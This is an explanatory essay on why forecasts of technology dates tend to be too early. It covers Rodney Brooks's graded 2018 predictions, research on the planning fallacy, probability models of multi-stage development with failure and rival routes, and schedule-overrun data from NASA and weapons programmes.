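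| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | About 6.5% in the third quarter |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo in 14 cities |
| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in part of one major US city | Not before 2032 | Waymo comes close in San Francisco, but Brooks does not count it |
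| A major city closes a large area to human drivers | Not before 2027, by 2031 | No city is close |
| The next big thing in AI beyond deep learning | Not before 2023, by 2027 | Large language models, in 2023 |
| A robot gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | Not before 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one task |
| A robot carries parcels from the van into the house | Not before 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
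| Tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week | Not before 2022, by 2026 | Both companies have paused |
| US rockets carry people into orbit again | Not before 2019, by 2021; a second company by 2022 | SpaceX in 2020, Boeing in 2024 |
| Cargo lands on Mars for later use by people | Not before 2026 | Nobody has launched it |
| Regular Hyperloop (vacuum-tube train) service between two cities | Not before 2050 | The last company has closed |

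Brooks's electric car prediction is the clearest success. He recalls that some people took offence at his pessimism in 2018. When electric cars' quarterly share of sales rose from 5.3% at the start of 2022 to 8.1% at the end of 2023, he thought he had been too pessimistic. *EV Sales May Be Starting to Rebound in the U.S.* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the third quarter of 2026 was the best for electric cars since the tax credits ended. Cox Automotive counts 262,649 sales that quarter, but a 30% share would have been about 1.2 million. Brooks now thinks that even 2027 was probably wildly optimistic for reaching 30%.

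The prediction about 50 cities is less settled, because Brooks judged it in July 2026, a year and a half before its deadline. He expected Waymo to reach ten cities in 2026 and saw no way for that number to grow fivefold in 2027. Waymo passed ten within weeks. He will probably still turn out to be right, because Waymo would have to go from 14 cities to 50 by the end of 2027, which would be remarkably fast.

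#### Why he considers himself an optimist

In January 2026, Brooks judged that his predictions had held up pretty well but that he had been a little too optimistic. Most of his "no earlier than" dates have survived, but they can still be too optimistic, because such a forecast fails only if the event comes early. If nothing has happened by 2028, "not before 2028" is correct, whether the event is one year away or fifty.

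A forecaster could exploit this by answering "not before 2050" to every row of the table. Those answers would so far have been wrong only about language models and the crewed launches, and arguably about Waymo, but they would have been useless for planning. A survey of Brooks's successes can therefore show only that the events did not happen before his dates, not how good those dates were.

Brooks did worse on his "by" dates, which are a harder test. SpaceX carried astronauts into orbit within his limit, but the second company, Boeing, was two years late. Weekly tourist flights to the edge of space will not happen by 2026, his limit. At the end of 2025 Blue Origin, one of the two companies in the business, announced plans to expand to three launch sites. A month later it paused the flights for two years to focus on a Moon landing for NASA. Brooks comments that outside events usually delay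 new technologies and only sometimes speed them up.

In the case of Mars, even doubling a promoter's estimate was far too optimistic. In 2018 SpaceX was promising to land cargo there by 2022. Rodney Brooks doubled the wait from four years to eight and predicted 2026. He now says he was taken in by the hype, and he doubts that anyone will land on Mars before 2040.

#### How far to trust the scores

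Brooks grades his own predictions, and some of the grades depend on how he interprets them. In 2018 he predicted the next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning", and he counts large language models as a success. But language models are deep learning systems, as his own description of their many-layered networks shows. A strict judge might say that they are an extension of deep learning, not the successor he predicted. He was still right that something would transform the field in those years and that researchers had already published the key idea.

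Brooks's treatment of driverless taxis is more of a problem. Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver, but remote staff can respond to a car's requests for help or send it instructions, and gig workers come to close doors that passengers leave open. Brooks therefore does not accept that Waymo has met the description he dated to 2032, although he acknowledges that its San Francisco service looked and felt like it by the start of 2025. For his 50-city prediction, however, he relaxed the definition to include cars with remote help.

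The relaxed definition makes the 50-city prediction harder for him to win, so using it there favored his critics. Under the same definition, his 2032 prediction would be about eight years too cautious, which would be his largest error in the table. His only remaining objection would be that Waymo sometimes chooses where to pick him up and does not always drop him at his door. Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the forecast. A taxi company that had planned on no driverless competition in San Francisco before 2032 would have been wrong, even though Waymo uses remote staff.

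Brooks also sometimes judges his own predictions too harshly. He predicted that conversational agents with long-term context would be in use by 2025, and he marks this as too optimistic on the grounds that language models have no proper memory of past events. But chatbots that could draw on a user's earlier conversations were on sale that year, so another judge might have counted the prediction as correct.

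A forecaster's score depends as much on which predictions are included as on how they are marked. Brooks nearly included a forecast that Bitcoin, then trading above $12,000, would fall to $200. He left it out because he had no expertise in the subject. That was sensible, but it means his score reflects his judgement in fields he had worked in or followed for decades.

Brooks also predicted no date or number for Falcon 9, the SpaceX rocket that has surprised him most, so the surprise does not appear among his errors. The rocket had flown 46 times in the eight years before 2018, and by January 2026 the total was 582. He puts the growth at 38% a year, which he calls very high for any complex technology, and admits that he did not foresee it.

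## Why do people underestimate how long their own work will take?

Most of the missed dates for driverless cars and green hydrogen came from people forecasting their own projects. Psychologists have studied such forecasts since the 1970s and have found that people usually expect to finish sooner than they do, even when they know their earlier work ran late.

### The planning fallacy

The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky named this error the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977). They remarked that scientists and writers notoriously underestimate how long a project will take, even though they have often missed their own schedules. Wishful thinking accounts for some of these errors, but people often underestimate even when they are penalized for it.

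Kahneman and Tversky blamed planners' reliance on the inside view, which means forecasting from the details of the project at hand instead of from how long similar projects took. Part of the problem is that many small risks combine into a large one. A building opens on time only if no supplier is late, no workers strike and the weather stays normal. Suppose ten such things could go wrong, each with a 10% chance and independently of the others. The chance that none of them happens is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A planner who considers the ten risks one at a time will judge each of them unlikely and expect to finish on time, but will be late about two times in three.

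Planners who know they tend to underestimate often add a margin for delays. Kahneman and Tversky warned that this margin is usually too small, because people don't move far enough from their original estimate. The outside view, which bases a forecast on how long similar past projects took, avoids this problem because those times already include delays from strikes and bad weather.

Knowing about the fallacy offers little protection. In *Uniqueness Bias*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) retell Kahneman's story about his own mistake. He and several colleagues planned to write a textbook and agreed that it would take about two years, with individual guesses ranging from one and a half to two and a half. Kahneman then asked the only member with much experience of textbooks how long such projects usually took. The expert could not recall one that had taken less than seven years, and said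 that about 40% were never finished. The group debated this for a few minutes, then carried on as before. They finished the book eight years later.

### Students' predictions against their results

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested the idea in five studies with university students. In the best known, they telephoned 37 psychology students in the last semester of their honours thesis. Each student gave a best estimate of when they would submit it, a date assuming everything went as well as possible, and a date assuming everything went as badly as possible. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis came in.

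| Assumption | Average prediction | Students who finished by their date |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as badly as possible | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, 64% longer than their best estimates. This understates the delay, because the averages cover only 33 students. The other four had still not submitted when the record ended, two semesters after the phone call. More than half of the students missed their worst-case dates, though a worst-case date should be one that people almost never miss.

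The students' predictions were still informative. Those who expected to take longer generally did, and the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77. The worst-case dates were much less biased than the best estimates but no more accurate, missing by an average of 23.2 days compared with 22.6 for the best estimates. Moving every date later improved the forecasts for students who finished very late and worsened them for those who finished on time.

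Buehler and colleagues asked 104 students to name one academic and one other task that they intended to finish in the coming week, such as an essay or a bicycle repair. The students expected the academic tasks to take 5.8 days and the others 5.0, but the academic tasks took 10.7 days and the others 9.2. On average, students were 74% sure they would finish their academic tasks by the dates they predicted, but they met only 37% of those dates.

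On average, the 62 students with an outside deadline had 12.9 days to finish their work, predicted that they would finish in 5.9 days, and finished in 11.0. The deadline was met by 81% of them, but only 39% met their own prediction. A launch date that a company announces for itself resembles the students' predictions more than their deadlines, because nobody outside the company enforces it.

People are much worse at predicting when they will finish than how many hours they will work. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, point out that the finishing date also depends on interruptions, competing tasks and procrastination, which people tend to leave out when they think about the work itself. People can also misjudge working time when the method is new. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which people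 predicted the time for short tasks about correctly when they worked without help, but tasks done with an AI assistant took almost a minute longer than they predicted.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people expected simple tasks to take 43 seconds with AI help, but they took 86. Writing the request took 49 of those seconds, longer than waiting for the answer and reading it. Perhaps people thought about getting the answer and forgot the time needed to write the request. On the easiest tasks, AI users were ten seconds slower than people working alone.

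### Why experience of being late doesn't help

People keep underestimating how long their work will take even after repeatedly missing their own target dates. To find out why, Buehler and colleagues asked 78 students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of coursework. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for doing the work, and 3% were about things that might go wrong. Only 7% were about past experience, and most of those were memories of finishing on time.

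When asked, the students could each describe a time they had missed their own predicted date and a time a friend had. Independent raters judged that the students gave more temporary and more specific reasons for their own delays than for their friends'. Such reasons make the past seem irrelevant. An academic who got nothing done last weekend because the in-laws were visiting can expect a productive weekend once they leave. However, the students chose which delays to describe, so they may have picked unusual ones.

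Another study tested whether reminders of past assignments help. The 123 students had one or two weeks to do a computer exercise that took about an hour, and the computer recorded when they finished. Some students only predicted when they would finish. Others first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group also worked out when they would finish if they behaved as usual, and described how that might happen.

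| Before predicting, students | Predicted | Actual | Finished by predicted date | Average error in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| did nothing else | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 29% | 1.8 days |
| recalled past assignments | 5.3 days | 6.3 days | 38% | 2.0 days |
| recalled them and applied them to this one | 7.0 days | 7.0 days | 60% | 1.9 days |

Remembering past tasks made almost no difference to the students' predictions. Applying those memories to the new task removed the bias toward early dates, but the predictions were about as inaccurate as before because some students now predicted dates that were much too late. Following their memories exactly would have made the predictions even less accurate, since the students recalled usually finishing about one day before a deadline but finished this exercise about four days before it.

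*Using Our Past to Predict Our Future* (Friesdorf, 2020) also found that people can know they tend to run late and still make optimistic predictions. In two studies with 322 participants, people reported that they finished projects slightly later than predicted on average, but this awareness did not make them less optimistic about their current project. Reference class forecasting, a more structured reminder that bases the forecast on a set of similar past projects, reduced the optimistic bias in three of four further studies.

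### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed several causes for the planning fallacy. People may rely too heavily on their plans, believe what they would like to be true, want to impress whoever is asking, or deliberately give an early date to win approval. All four produce dates that are too early, so researchers cannot use a list of missed dates to distinguish them, but they can use some experiments to do so.

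*Plan-based thinking.* The students who thought aloud talked mostly about their plans, as this explanation predicts. Changing how people plan also changes their forecasts. Wiese and colleagues asked some participants to plan backwards from the finished task to the present. In all four experiments, these people predicted later finishing dates than people who planned forwards. In the one experiment that recorded when participants finished, their predictions were also less biased. However, Wiese and colleagues cite earlier work in which a detailed, concrete plan sometimes made people even more optimistic.

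People underestimate how long their work will take partly because they plan for few problems, but imagining more problems may not change their estimates. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) asked 81 students to write a best-case, worst-case or realistic account of how they would complete an assignment. The realistic accounts mentioned an average of 0.5 problems, close to the 0.1 in the best cases and far from the 5.9 in the worst cases. The students who wrote a worst case still expected to finish 1.4 days before the deadline, about the same as the others. On average, the students finished right at the deadline, and 20% missed it, though none had expected to.

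The students in that experiment had good reason to ignore their worst cases, since outside raters also found them less plausible. Newby-Clark and colleagues therefore varied how plausible the scenarios were, and found that people disregarded even plausible pessimistic ones. People did consider the pessimistic scenarios when predicting how long *someone else* would take. They had the same information in both cases, so the difference probably comes from wishful thinking about themselves.

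Incentives to finish early can also make people underestimate how long a task will take. People who expect a tax refund are more optimistic about when they will file their return than people who expect none. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, summarise research suggesting that such incentives work by drawing attention towards plans and away from past experience. Wishful thinking and plan-based thinking may therefore be parts of one process, in which wanting to finish soon makes people focus more on their plans.

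*The Planning Fallacy* (Brunnermeier et al., 2008) presents an economic model in which some self-deception is worthwhile. Believing that little work lies ahead is pleasant now, but it leads people to spread the work badly and rush later. The model fits experiments in which bad planning increased with rewards for speed and disappeared when the task was not unpleasant. It fits less well with Kahneman and Tversky's observation that people underestimate even when doing so is to their disadvantage.

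People may give optimistic estimates because they want to impress others. For example, a student who tells a researcher that an essay will be done on Tuesday may only want to look diligent. To test this, Buehler and colleagues told half of the students in their study of weekly tasks that the purpose was to check the accuracy of their predictions. These students had more reason to be honest, but they were just as optimistic as the others. However, a reader's comment on the *planning fallacy* page of the discussion site LessWrong quotes a Wikipedia passage about an experiment in which the bias disappeared when people made their predictions anonymously. The comment gives no details of the method, so it deserves much less weight than a test whose design and results are known.

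Some underestimates may be deliberate. The planning fallacy doesn't require deceit, since students underestimate how long they will take to fix a bicycle even though they gain nothing by lying. But the experiments cannot rule out deceit where money is at stake. Buehler and colleagues accept that promoters of large construction schemes may knowingly understate costs and completion times to get political approval. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe managers who present a project as unprecedented because novelty attracts funding. In their survey of IT managers, those who considered their project more unusual were also more likely to say that its initial plan had reflected political intent instead of the most likely outcome, though the correlation was weak (0.19).

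A developer's launch date can be too early by honest mistake or on purpose, and the difference matters in practice. A founder who sincerely expects to launch in 2028 will hire staff and order parts for that year, and might change the date after seeing the record of similar products. A founder who announces 2028 but privately expects 2031 already knows about the delay, so showing them the record would achieve nothing. Outsiders could look for the difference in the company's spending, since a company that believes its date has to prepare for it.

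### Late projects in organisations

Organisations have more experience than students and employ professional planners, but their projects also run late. Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Overspend?*, found that public-sector IT projects took 24% longer than expected on average, although the typical project had no cost overrun. *Double Whammy* (2013) reports that schedules overran by 22% in ten earlier studies of IT projects. These delays are much smaller than the 64% in the thesis study.

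An average overrun doesn't show how badly the worst projects went. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, examined 1,471 IT projects and found an average cost overrun of 27%. The worst sixth cost an average of 200% more than planned and took almost 70% longer.

*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025) compares IT with 22 other types of project and concludes that IT has the highest risk of extreme cost overruns. It uses a statistical distribution in which a number called alpha determines how quickly overruns become rarer as they get larger. Doubling the size of an extreme overrun makes it one-eighth as likely if alpha is 3, but half as likely if alpha is 1. IT was the only type with an alpha of 1 or less, a level at which the distribution has no finite average. The average overrun in a sample therefore tends to keep rising as researchers add projects,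 because they eventually include a bigger disaster than any before. This means the 27% average from 2011 depends heavily on which disasters were in the sample.

The paper suggests that custom designs and hasty decisions cause the extreme cases, and that standard modules protect against them. Solar panels and wind turbines have a better record than hydrogen plants, which fits this explanation. The comparison covers only costs, so it doesn't show that IT completion dates are equally unpredictable.

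Some organisations plan well. *Planning for the planning fallacy*, a paper published by the Project Management Institute, describes two sets of projects, one of which had little or no planning fallacy in cost or duration. Projects of all sizes in that set overran by about the same small amount.

#### Managers who think their project is unique

Kahneman and Tversky suggested that people ignore the record of other cases when their own seems unique, and that a case seems more unique to people who know it in detail and are deeply involved in it, as developers of a new technology are. To test whether seeing a project as unique is associated with poor results, Flyvbjerg and colleagues asked the managers of 219 completed IT projects in 34 organisations to rate from 1 to 10 how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others.

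Each extra point managers gave their project for being unusual was associated with a cost overrun about five percentage points higher. The estimated risk of an extreme overrun, of 76% or more, was 1% for projects rated 1 and 37% for projects rated 10. The managers had also exaggerated how unusual their projects were. The researchers found a similar project in the same organisation or industry for all 59 projects rated 7 or higher. One manager in the Czech Republic gave a 10 to the installation of a standard warehouse package that the company already ran in nearly 1,000 other places, explaining that nobody had used it in that country before.

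The findings are much weaker on dates than on costs. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no relationship between perceived uniqueness and delay in the 108 projects with schedule data. The correlation was 0.05, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about half the time. *The Uniqueness Trap*, a version for managers by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, leaves out this result but still warns readers that their projects will probably be late if they ignore its advice.

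Even the finding on costs has another possible explanation. The managers gave their ratings after the projects had ended, and a project that went badly wrong may look more unusual in hindsight. Flyvbjerg and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out statistically, although they think it more likely that the belief in uniqueness came first. One similar project in an industry proves that a new project is not unique, but it is weak evidence of how long the new one will take.

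### Outsiders make different mistakes

People seem to be more realistic about other people's delays than about their own. Buehler and colleagues tested this in their last study by giving 123 new students information about the people who had done the computer exercise without any reminders. Each new student learned one person's deadline and the finishing time that person had predicted, along with the person's plans, past record or both.

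The observers predicted that the work would take 8.5 days on average. The people doing it predicted 5.5 days, and it took 6.8. Neither group was significantly more accurate than the other. Almost half of the observers mentioned the person's past record when explaining their forecast, compared with 2% of the people themselves. Observers who saw only the plans still predicted 8.0 days, so knowledge of the past cannot fully explain their caution. Observers were also much more likely than the people doing the work to think of possible obstacles.

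Buehler and colleagues suggest that observers may have predicted dates that were too late partly because the students' record was misleading. The students remembered finishing similar work close to the deadline but did this exercise early. The researchers expected observers to predict dates that were too early when a task took longer than similar tasks had in the past. Outsiders do sometimes underestimate. *FrontierFinance* (2026) reports that a finance professional who helped design a set of work exercises estimated that analysts would need 12.5 hours for each, but they needed more than 18. The professional had imagined people who already knew the routine, and the analysts also had to follow unfamiliar instructions.

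Chen and colleagues provide a much larger test, using 6,150 markets on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. In these markets, users invited others to bet on their personal goals, such as finishing a draft by Friday. The price of a bet can be read as a probability. The final prices implied that people would succeed 49.4% of the time, but they succeeded 45.0% of the time. In markets about outside events, the gap was only 0.9 points. A personal goal priced at 50% came true about 39% of the time.

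The person with the goal did not cause this optimism by betting on it, since the gap was even larger in markets where they never traded. During the first day, other users pushed the prices of outside events down by 4.5 points, towards the rate at which such events usually happen, but pushed the prices of personal goals down by only 0.8 points. They showed no such generosity about outcomes the person would not want, such as falling ill. The person with the goal made much of the later correction, often on the final day.

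These markets differ from a forecast of a product launch because users bet on whether something will happen by a date, and the person who sets the goal also controls the result. But an investor who reads a start-up's launch date is in a similar position to Manifold's users. The investor knows the goal, wishes the company well and cannot see how the work is going. Being an outsider does little to prevent underestimation if the forecaster starts from the insider's date.

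### From launch dates to adoption dates

The evidence on the planning fallacy applies most directly to developers' own launch dates, which are forecasts of when people will finish their own work, often with a reward for speed and no outside deadline. Anyone given such a date has good reason to expect a later launch. The size of the delay is less certain, since the average delays in these studies range from almost nothing to more than 60%.

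Adoption depends on whether buyers want the product, regulators allow it and suppliers can make enough of it. For most of these people, adoption isn't a task to finish, and no single plan covers it. Correcting the launch date also matters far less to an adoption forecast than uncertainty about how long the product will take to spread after launch. If a developer promises a product in two years, a delay of 24%, as in the public-sector IT projects, adds about six months, and one of 64%, as in the thesis study, adds about 15. Among the products that Gross and colleagues followed, the time from first sale to wide use ranged from 5 to 46 years.

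When a product is still far from working, the delay before launch can be a large part of the wait for mass adoption. Driverless taxis arrived years after the dates executives had given, and Kahneman's textbook took four times as long as planned.

Competition can make adoption less vulnerable to delays than any one company's schedule. Suppose five firms are developing the same product and each has a 30% chance of launching by its announced date, roughly the students' success rate with their theses. If their chances are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one launches on time, and buyers don't need all five. The calculation fails if the firms face the same obstacle, as the carmakers did when they all needed software that could handle ordinary streets.

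Adopting a new technology sometimes requires a project. A factory that switches to hydrogen has to rebuild its equipment, and a firm that adopts new software has to install it and retrain its staff. The people in charge will probably underestimate how long this takes, so a forecaster who adds up the official plans of plant owners, grid companies and software departments will probably be too optimistic as well. Buying a phone involves no such project, so the planning fallacy is a better reason to expect delays in industrial technology than in consumer goods.

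A forecaster who works from past adoption rates rather than anyone's plan has no obvious reason to make this error, and moving that forecast later to correct for the planning fallacy could make it worse. In the last student study, the observers' predictions were already 1.7 days too late. Adding the 1.3 days by which the students had underestimated would have made them three days too late, for a task that took less than seven.

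## Why are dates harder to forecast while a technology is still emerging?

A forecaster with no stake in a technology has no reason to fall for the planning fallacy, but can still give a date that is much too early. A technology that works only in demonstrations must usually pass through several stages before mass adoption. Nobody knows how long each stage will last, and any of them can end in failure. Even a forecaster who understands every stage accurately will get the date wrong by simply adding up the time each is likely to take.

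### Adding up the stages

Suppose a new kind of battery has three stages left. Engineers have to make it reliable, a company has to learn to manufacture it cheaply, and buyers have to adopt it. Each stage has a median duration of four years, so it is as likely to take less than four years as more. The stages happen one after another, and their lengths are independent.

Durations like these usually have a long right tail, with a few lasting far longer than the rest. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), a RAND study, covers 44 chemical, oil and mineral plants, most of them the first of their kind. Companies usually allow one to six months to start up a finished plant. The great majority of these plants took four months or less, but the slowest took 34, which helped raise the average to seven.

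Forecasters often describe such durations with a lognormal distribution, in which a stage is as likely to take more than twice its median as less than half of it. The spread is the standard deviation of the duration's natural logarithm. With a median of four years and a spread of 0.8, about two-thirds of stages last between 1.8 and 9 years. The most likely duration is only 4 × e^(−0.64), or 2.1 years, because long durations are spread over a wider range than short ones. The average is 4 × e^(0.32), or 5.5 years, because a few very long stages raise it.

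| Method | Forecast for all three stages | Chance of finishing by then, if no stage fails |
|---|---|---|
| Add the most likely durations | about 6 years | about 4% |
| Add the medians | 12 years | about 36% |
| Take the median of the total | about 14.5 years | 50% |
| Add the averages | about 16.5 years | about 60% |

A planner who asks what normally happens at each stage will probably picture the most likely duration and promise the battery in six years. Adding the median durations gives a later date, but it is still too early almost two times in three. A stage that goes very well finishes two or three years early, while one that goes badly can run ten years late, so early finishes rarely make up for the delays.

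The 14.5-year figure is the forecaster's true median, so it is not a late estimate. The 80% range around it runs from about 8 to 28 years, so even a forecaster who did the arithmetic correctly would have little idea of the year.

These results depend on the spread. As a rough check, the dates for the 13 products that Gross and colleagues followed imply a spread of about 0.7 for the time from invention to first sale and about 0.5 for the time from first sale to wide use. With a spread of 0.5, the first three forecasts in the table become about 9, 12 and 13 years, and adding the medians is off by only a year. The true spread for new technologies is probably larger than those products suggest, because the sample left out failures.

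The results also depend on the stages being unrelated. An awkward battery chemistry, for example, could slow the laboratory, the factory and the carmakers alike. In the extreme case where all three stages always take equally long, adding the medians gives the correct median for the total, 12 years, but the 80% range widens to about 4 to 33 years.

Companies can save time by overlapping the stages of a project, but this is harder with new technology. Merrow and his co-authors write that construction of a plant usually begins before the design is half complete, but that construction of a pioneer plant may have to wait until the design is nearly finished.

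### When a stage can fail

The example so far assumes that every stage eventually succeeds. If each stage instead has a 75% chance of success, the battery gets through all three in 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%, of cases. The battery then has a 58% chance of never reaching mass adoption, so there is no median date. The 14.5 years is the median only for the cases in which it succeeds, and a forecaster who quotes it without saying so leaves out the chance of failure.

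The same assumptions give very different forecasts as the battery moves forward:

| Stages left | Chance of ever arriving | Median wait if it arrives | Median date, counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 14.5 years | none |
| 2 | 56% | 9 years | 19 years |
| 1 | 75% | 4 years | nearly 6 years |

With two stages left, the median date is when half of all such batteries have arrived. Only 56% ever arrive, so half of the total is 89% of the successful ones, and it takes about 19 years for that many to arrive. With all three stages left, the forecast has no median date. Completing the first stage puts the median about 19 years away, and completing the second puts it about six years away.

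Some projects fail after many years of work. The US Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) describes three military programmes that could not overcome development problems. The Army ended its M-10 Booker combat vehicle programme after more than seven years. The Navy cut its order for Constellation frigates from 20 ships to two after more than five years. In late 2025 the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling a new control system for GPS satellites after 13 years and more than $7 billion. Major weapons now take just over 12 years to deliver on average, but this figure covers only programmes that have delivered or have set a delivery date.

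### Several routes to the same goal

The three-stage model assumes that everything depends on one battery. In *Technology Forecasting*, the essayist Gwern argues that this assumption makes pessimistic forecasters overconfident. A critic shows that one difficult step in a proposed technology will probably fail and concludes that the whole goal is out of reach. But engineers can often replace the step, avoid it or switch to a different design, so the technology fails only if every approach fails.

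Gwern points out that someone could have correctly told the Wright brothers that their methods would never produce the flight of a bird, but would have been wrong to conclude that people could not fly. Vacuum tubes reached a limit on how small they could be made, but computing kept improving because transistors replaced them. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, pursued several ways of producing the nuclear material at the same time. Each had serious obstacles, but the project needed only one to work.

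Multiplying probabilities along a chain can therefore give an answer that is much too low. Gwern's example is cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. A sceptic might multiply a 10% chance of dying in a hospital by a 10% chance of quick preservation, and so on, until the result is close to zero. But some of these steps are not necessary, since people can die outside a hospital and still be frozen. Likewise, the true chance in the battery example is higher than 42% if "failure" at the factory stage means only that the first manufacturing method fails.

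Suppose four groups pursue different batteries, each with the same three stages and the same chances, and the groups succeed or fail independently. Each route fails 57.8% of the time, so all four fail with probability 0.578^4, or about 11%.

| Independent routes | Chance that at least one succeeds | Median date, counting failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | none |
| 2 | 67% | 18 to 19 years |
| 3 | 81% | about 14 years |
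| 4 | 89% | about 12 years |

With four routes, the median date is back to 12 years, the same figure the naive planner got by adding the medians for a single route. Someone who ignores long tails and failures, and also overlooks rival routes, may therefore arrive at a reasonable date for the goal as a whole because the two mistakes can cancel out.

However, the date for the goal differs from the date for any one product. An investor in one of the four batteries has a 42% chance of seeing it succeed, and a rival's success may reduce that. A government planning charging stations can use the 89% chance that at least one succeeds, because any of the four would serve its purpose.

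Gwern's essay is more useful for deciding whether something will happen than when. It recommends extrapolating a trend by 20 years, which it calls "in the grand scheme of things, a minor error of timing". For a company choosing the year to build a factory, a 20-year error would be major. The Manhattan Project is also a favourable example, because it succeeded and because, as Gwern notes, money was not a constraint. Most technologies compete for funds, and a backer who splits a fixed budget among four routes may slow them all.

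### How independent are the routes?

Routes count separately only if the obstacles that would stop one would not also stop the others. Suppose the four batteries use different chemistries, so each has its own laboratory stage, but all need the same scarce mineral and the same reluctant buyers. The chance that at least one gets out of the laboratory is 99.6%, so the three extra chemistries nearly eliminate the risk in the first stage. They don't reduce the risk in the two later stages, which all four batteries share. The chance of reaching mass adoption is therefore 0.996 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%, instead of 89%, and the median date moves beyond 20 years.

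Many routes to a new technology could fail for the same reasons, as was true of the driverless car and green hydrogen projects. Counting companies or projects can therefore make a technology look much more likely to succeed than it is. It is better to list the reasons each one might fail and count how many they all share.

Gwern accepts that some goals depend on a single bottleneck, and contrasts two proposals for producing human genomes with chosen traits. One is to select embryos over many laboratory generations, which requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again. There is probably only one effective procedure for that, so the plan fails if the procedure doesn't work. The other is to assemble a genome from scratch, and chemists have many ways to join its building blocks. Gwern expected genome assembly to arrive first, even though embryo selection had a considerable head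 start. The laws of physics can also make a goal impossible by any route.

Many products, by contrast, need several parts to be ready together. In later work, Dubos and Saleh treat a spacecraft as a portfolio of instruments and examine how their number and maturity affect the delivery date. Suppose a craft needs four instruments, and each takes a median of four years with the same spread as before. If engineers start all four together, the median wait for the last one is about 9 years. If the craft needed only one of the four, the median wait for the first would be less than 2 years, even though each instrument would take just as long to develop.

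An inventor and a critic may forecast very different dates because the inventor thinks any one of four parts would be enough, while the critic thinks all four are needed. Asking engineers what they would do if a given part failed can often settle the disagreement. If they can name a substitute that somebody is already working on, the part is not a bottleneck.

### What happens to schedules when technology is immature

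If uncertain stages make dates hard to forecast, forecasts should improve as a technology matures and fewer stages remain. Researchers have tested this mainly on spacecraft and weapons, because governments record those projects' official schedules and technology readiness levels (TRLs), which rate technical maturity on a nine-step scale.

Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, calculated how far each of 28 NASA programmes overran its first schedule. They gave each programme a single technology readiness level by averaging the levels of its components, weighted by cost, and rounding down. They then fitted a curve to the worst overrun at each level.

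| TRL at the start | Average overrun | Worst overrun on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (validated in the laboratory) | 78% | about 210% |
| 5 | 57% | about 120% |
| 6 (demonstrated in a relevant environment) | 20% | about 67% |
| 7 | 19% | about 38% |
| 8 (complete and qualified) | 7% | about 21% |

Both columns fall steadily. The average overrun could come entirely from planners' optimism, and a planner who is always too optimistic by the same percentage can correct for it. The narrowing range is better evidence that immaturity itself makes dates hard to forecast. At every level at least one programme finished almost on time, so a low TRL doesn't guarantee delay. Dubos and colleagues suspect that the punctual programmes at levels 4 and 5 had started with a generous margin, but they had no data to check this.

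They also calculated that a programme starting at TRL 6 should add 43% to its schedule to limit its risk of being late to 20%. A programme starting at TRL 4 with a 40% margin would have about an 80% risk of being late.

These margins are rough because there were only about six programmes at each level. Dubos and colleagues had too little data to find the real distribution of overruns, so they assumed a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. If overruns have a long right tail, as in the battery example, the margins for low risks are too small. *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change* (Conrow, 2011), a later comment, examines their claims about schedule risk and its probability distributions.

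Weapons programmes show the same pattern, though the difference in delay is smaller. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) assessed 54 programmes and found that only 15% had begun development with all their technologies mature. Programmes that started with mature technology were an average of 7 months (9%) behind their first full schedule estimates, while those that started with immature technology were 13 months (13%) behind. Development costs had grown by 9% in the first group and 41% in the second. Two years later, GAO reported cost growth of 2.6% with mature technology and 32.3% without it.

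The four-point gap in delay is much smaller than the gap between NASA's programmes, but many of the weapons were still in development, so their final delays were unknown. The gap was wider among programmes that had reached their design review, usually about halfway through development. Those with a stable design at that point were 11 months late on average, and the others 29 months. The 11-month figure excludes the V-22 aircraft, whose design changed a great deal after its review, so the comparison somewhat understates the stable group's delay.

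*Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (Marshall and Meckling, 1962), a RAND study of American military equipment, found that ten weapon systems took an average of 1.5 times as long as early estimates had predicted, and the worst took 2.5 times as long. It reports that time estimates were more accurate for less ambitious projects and at later stages of development, but gives figures by level of ambition only for costs. Experts sorted 22 systems by how large a technical advance each required. Production costs were about 1.3 times the early estimate for small advances, but between 3.4 and 5 times for large ones, depending on how analysts adjusted for inflation and the number of units built.

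Marshall and Meckling expected great uncertainty to produce large errors in both directions, and wondered why so much of the error went one way. They suggested that contractors and military officers had strong incentives to be optimistic and faced only small penalties for being wrong. Adding up the most likely durations would produce errors in the same direction even if everyone were honest. In the battery example, this method makes the forecast less than half as long as it should be. We can't separate the two causes using records from the time, but both probably contributed.

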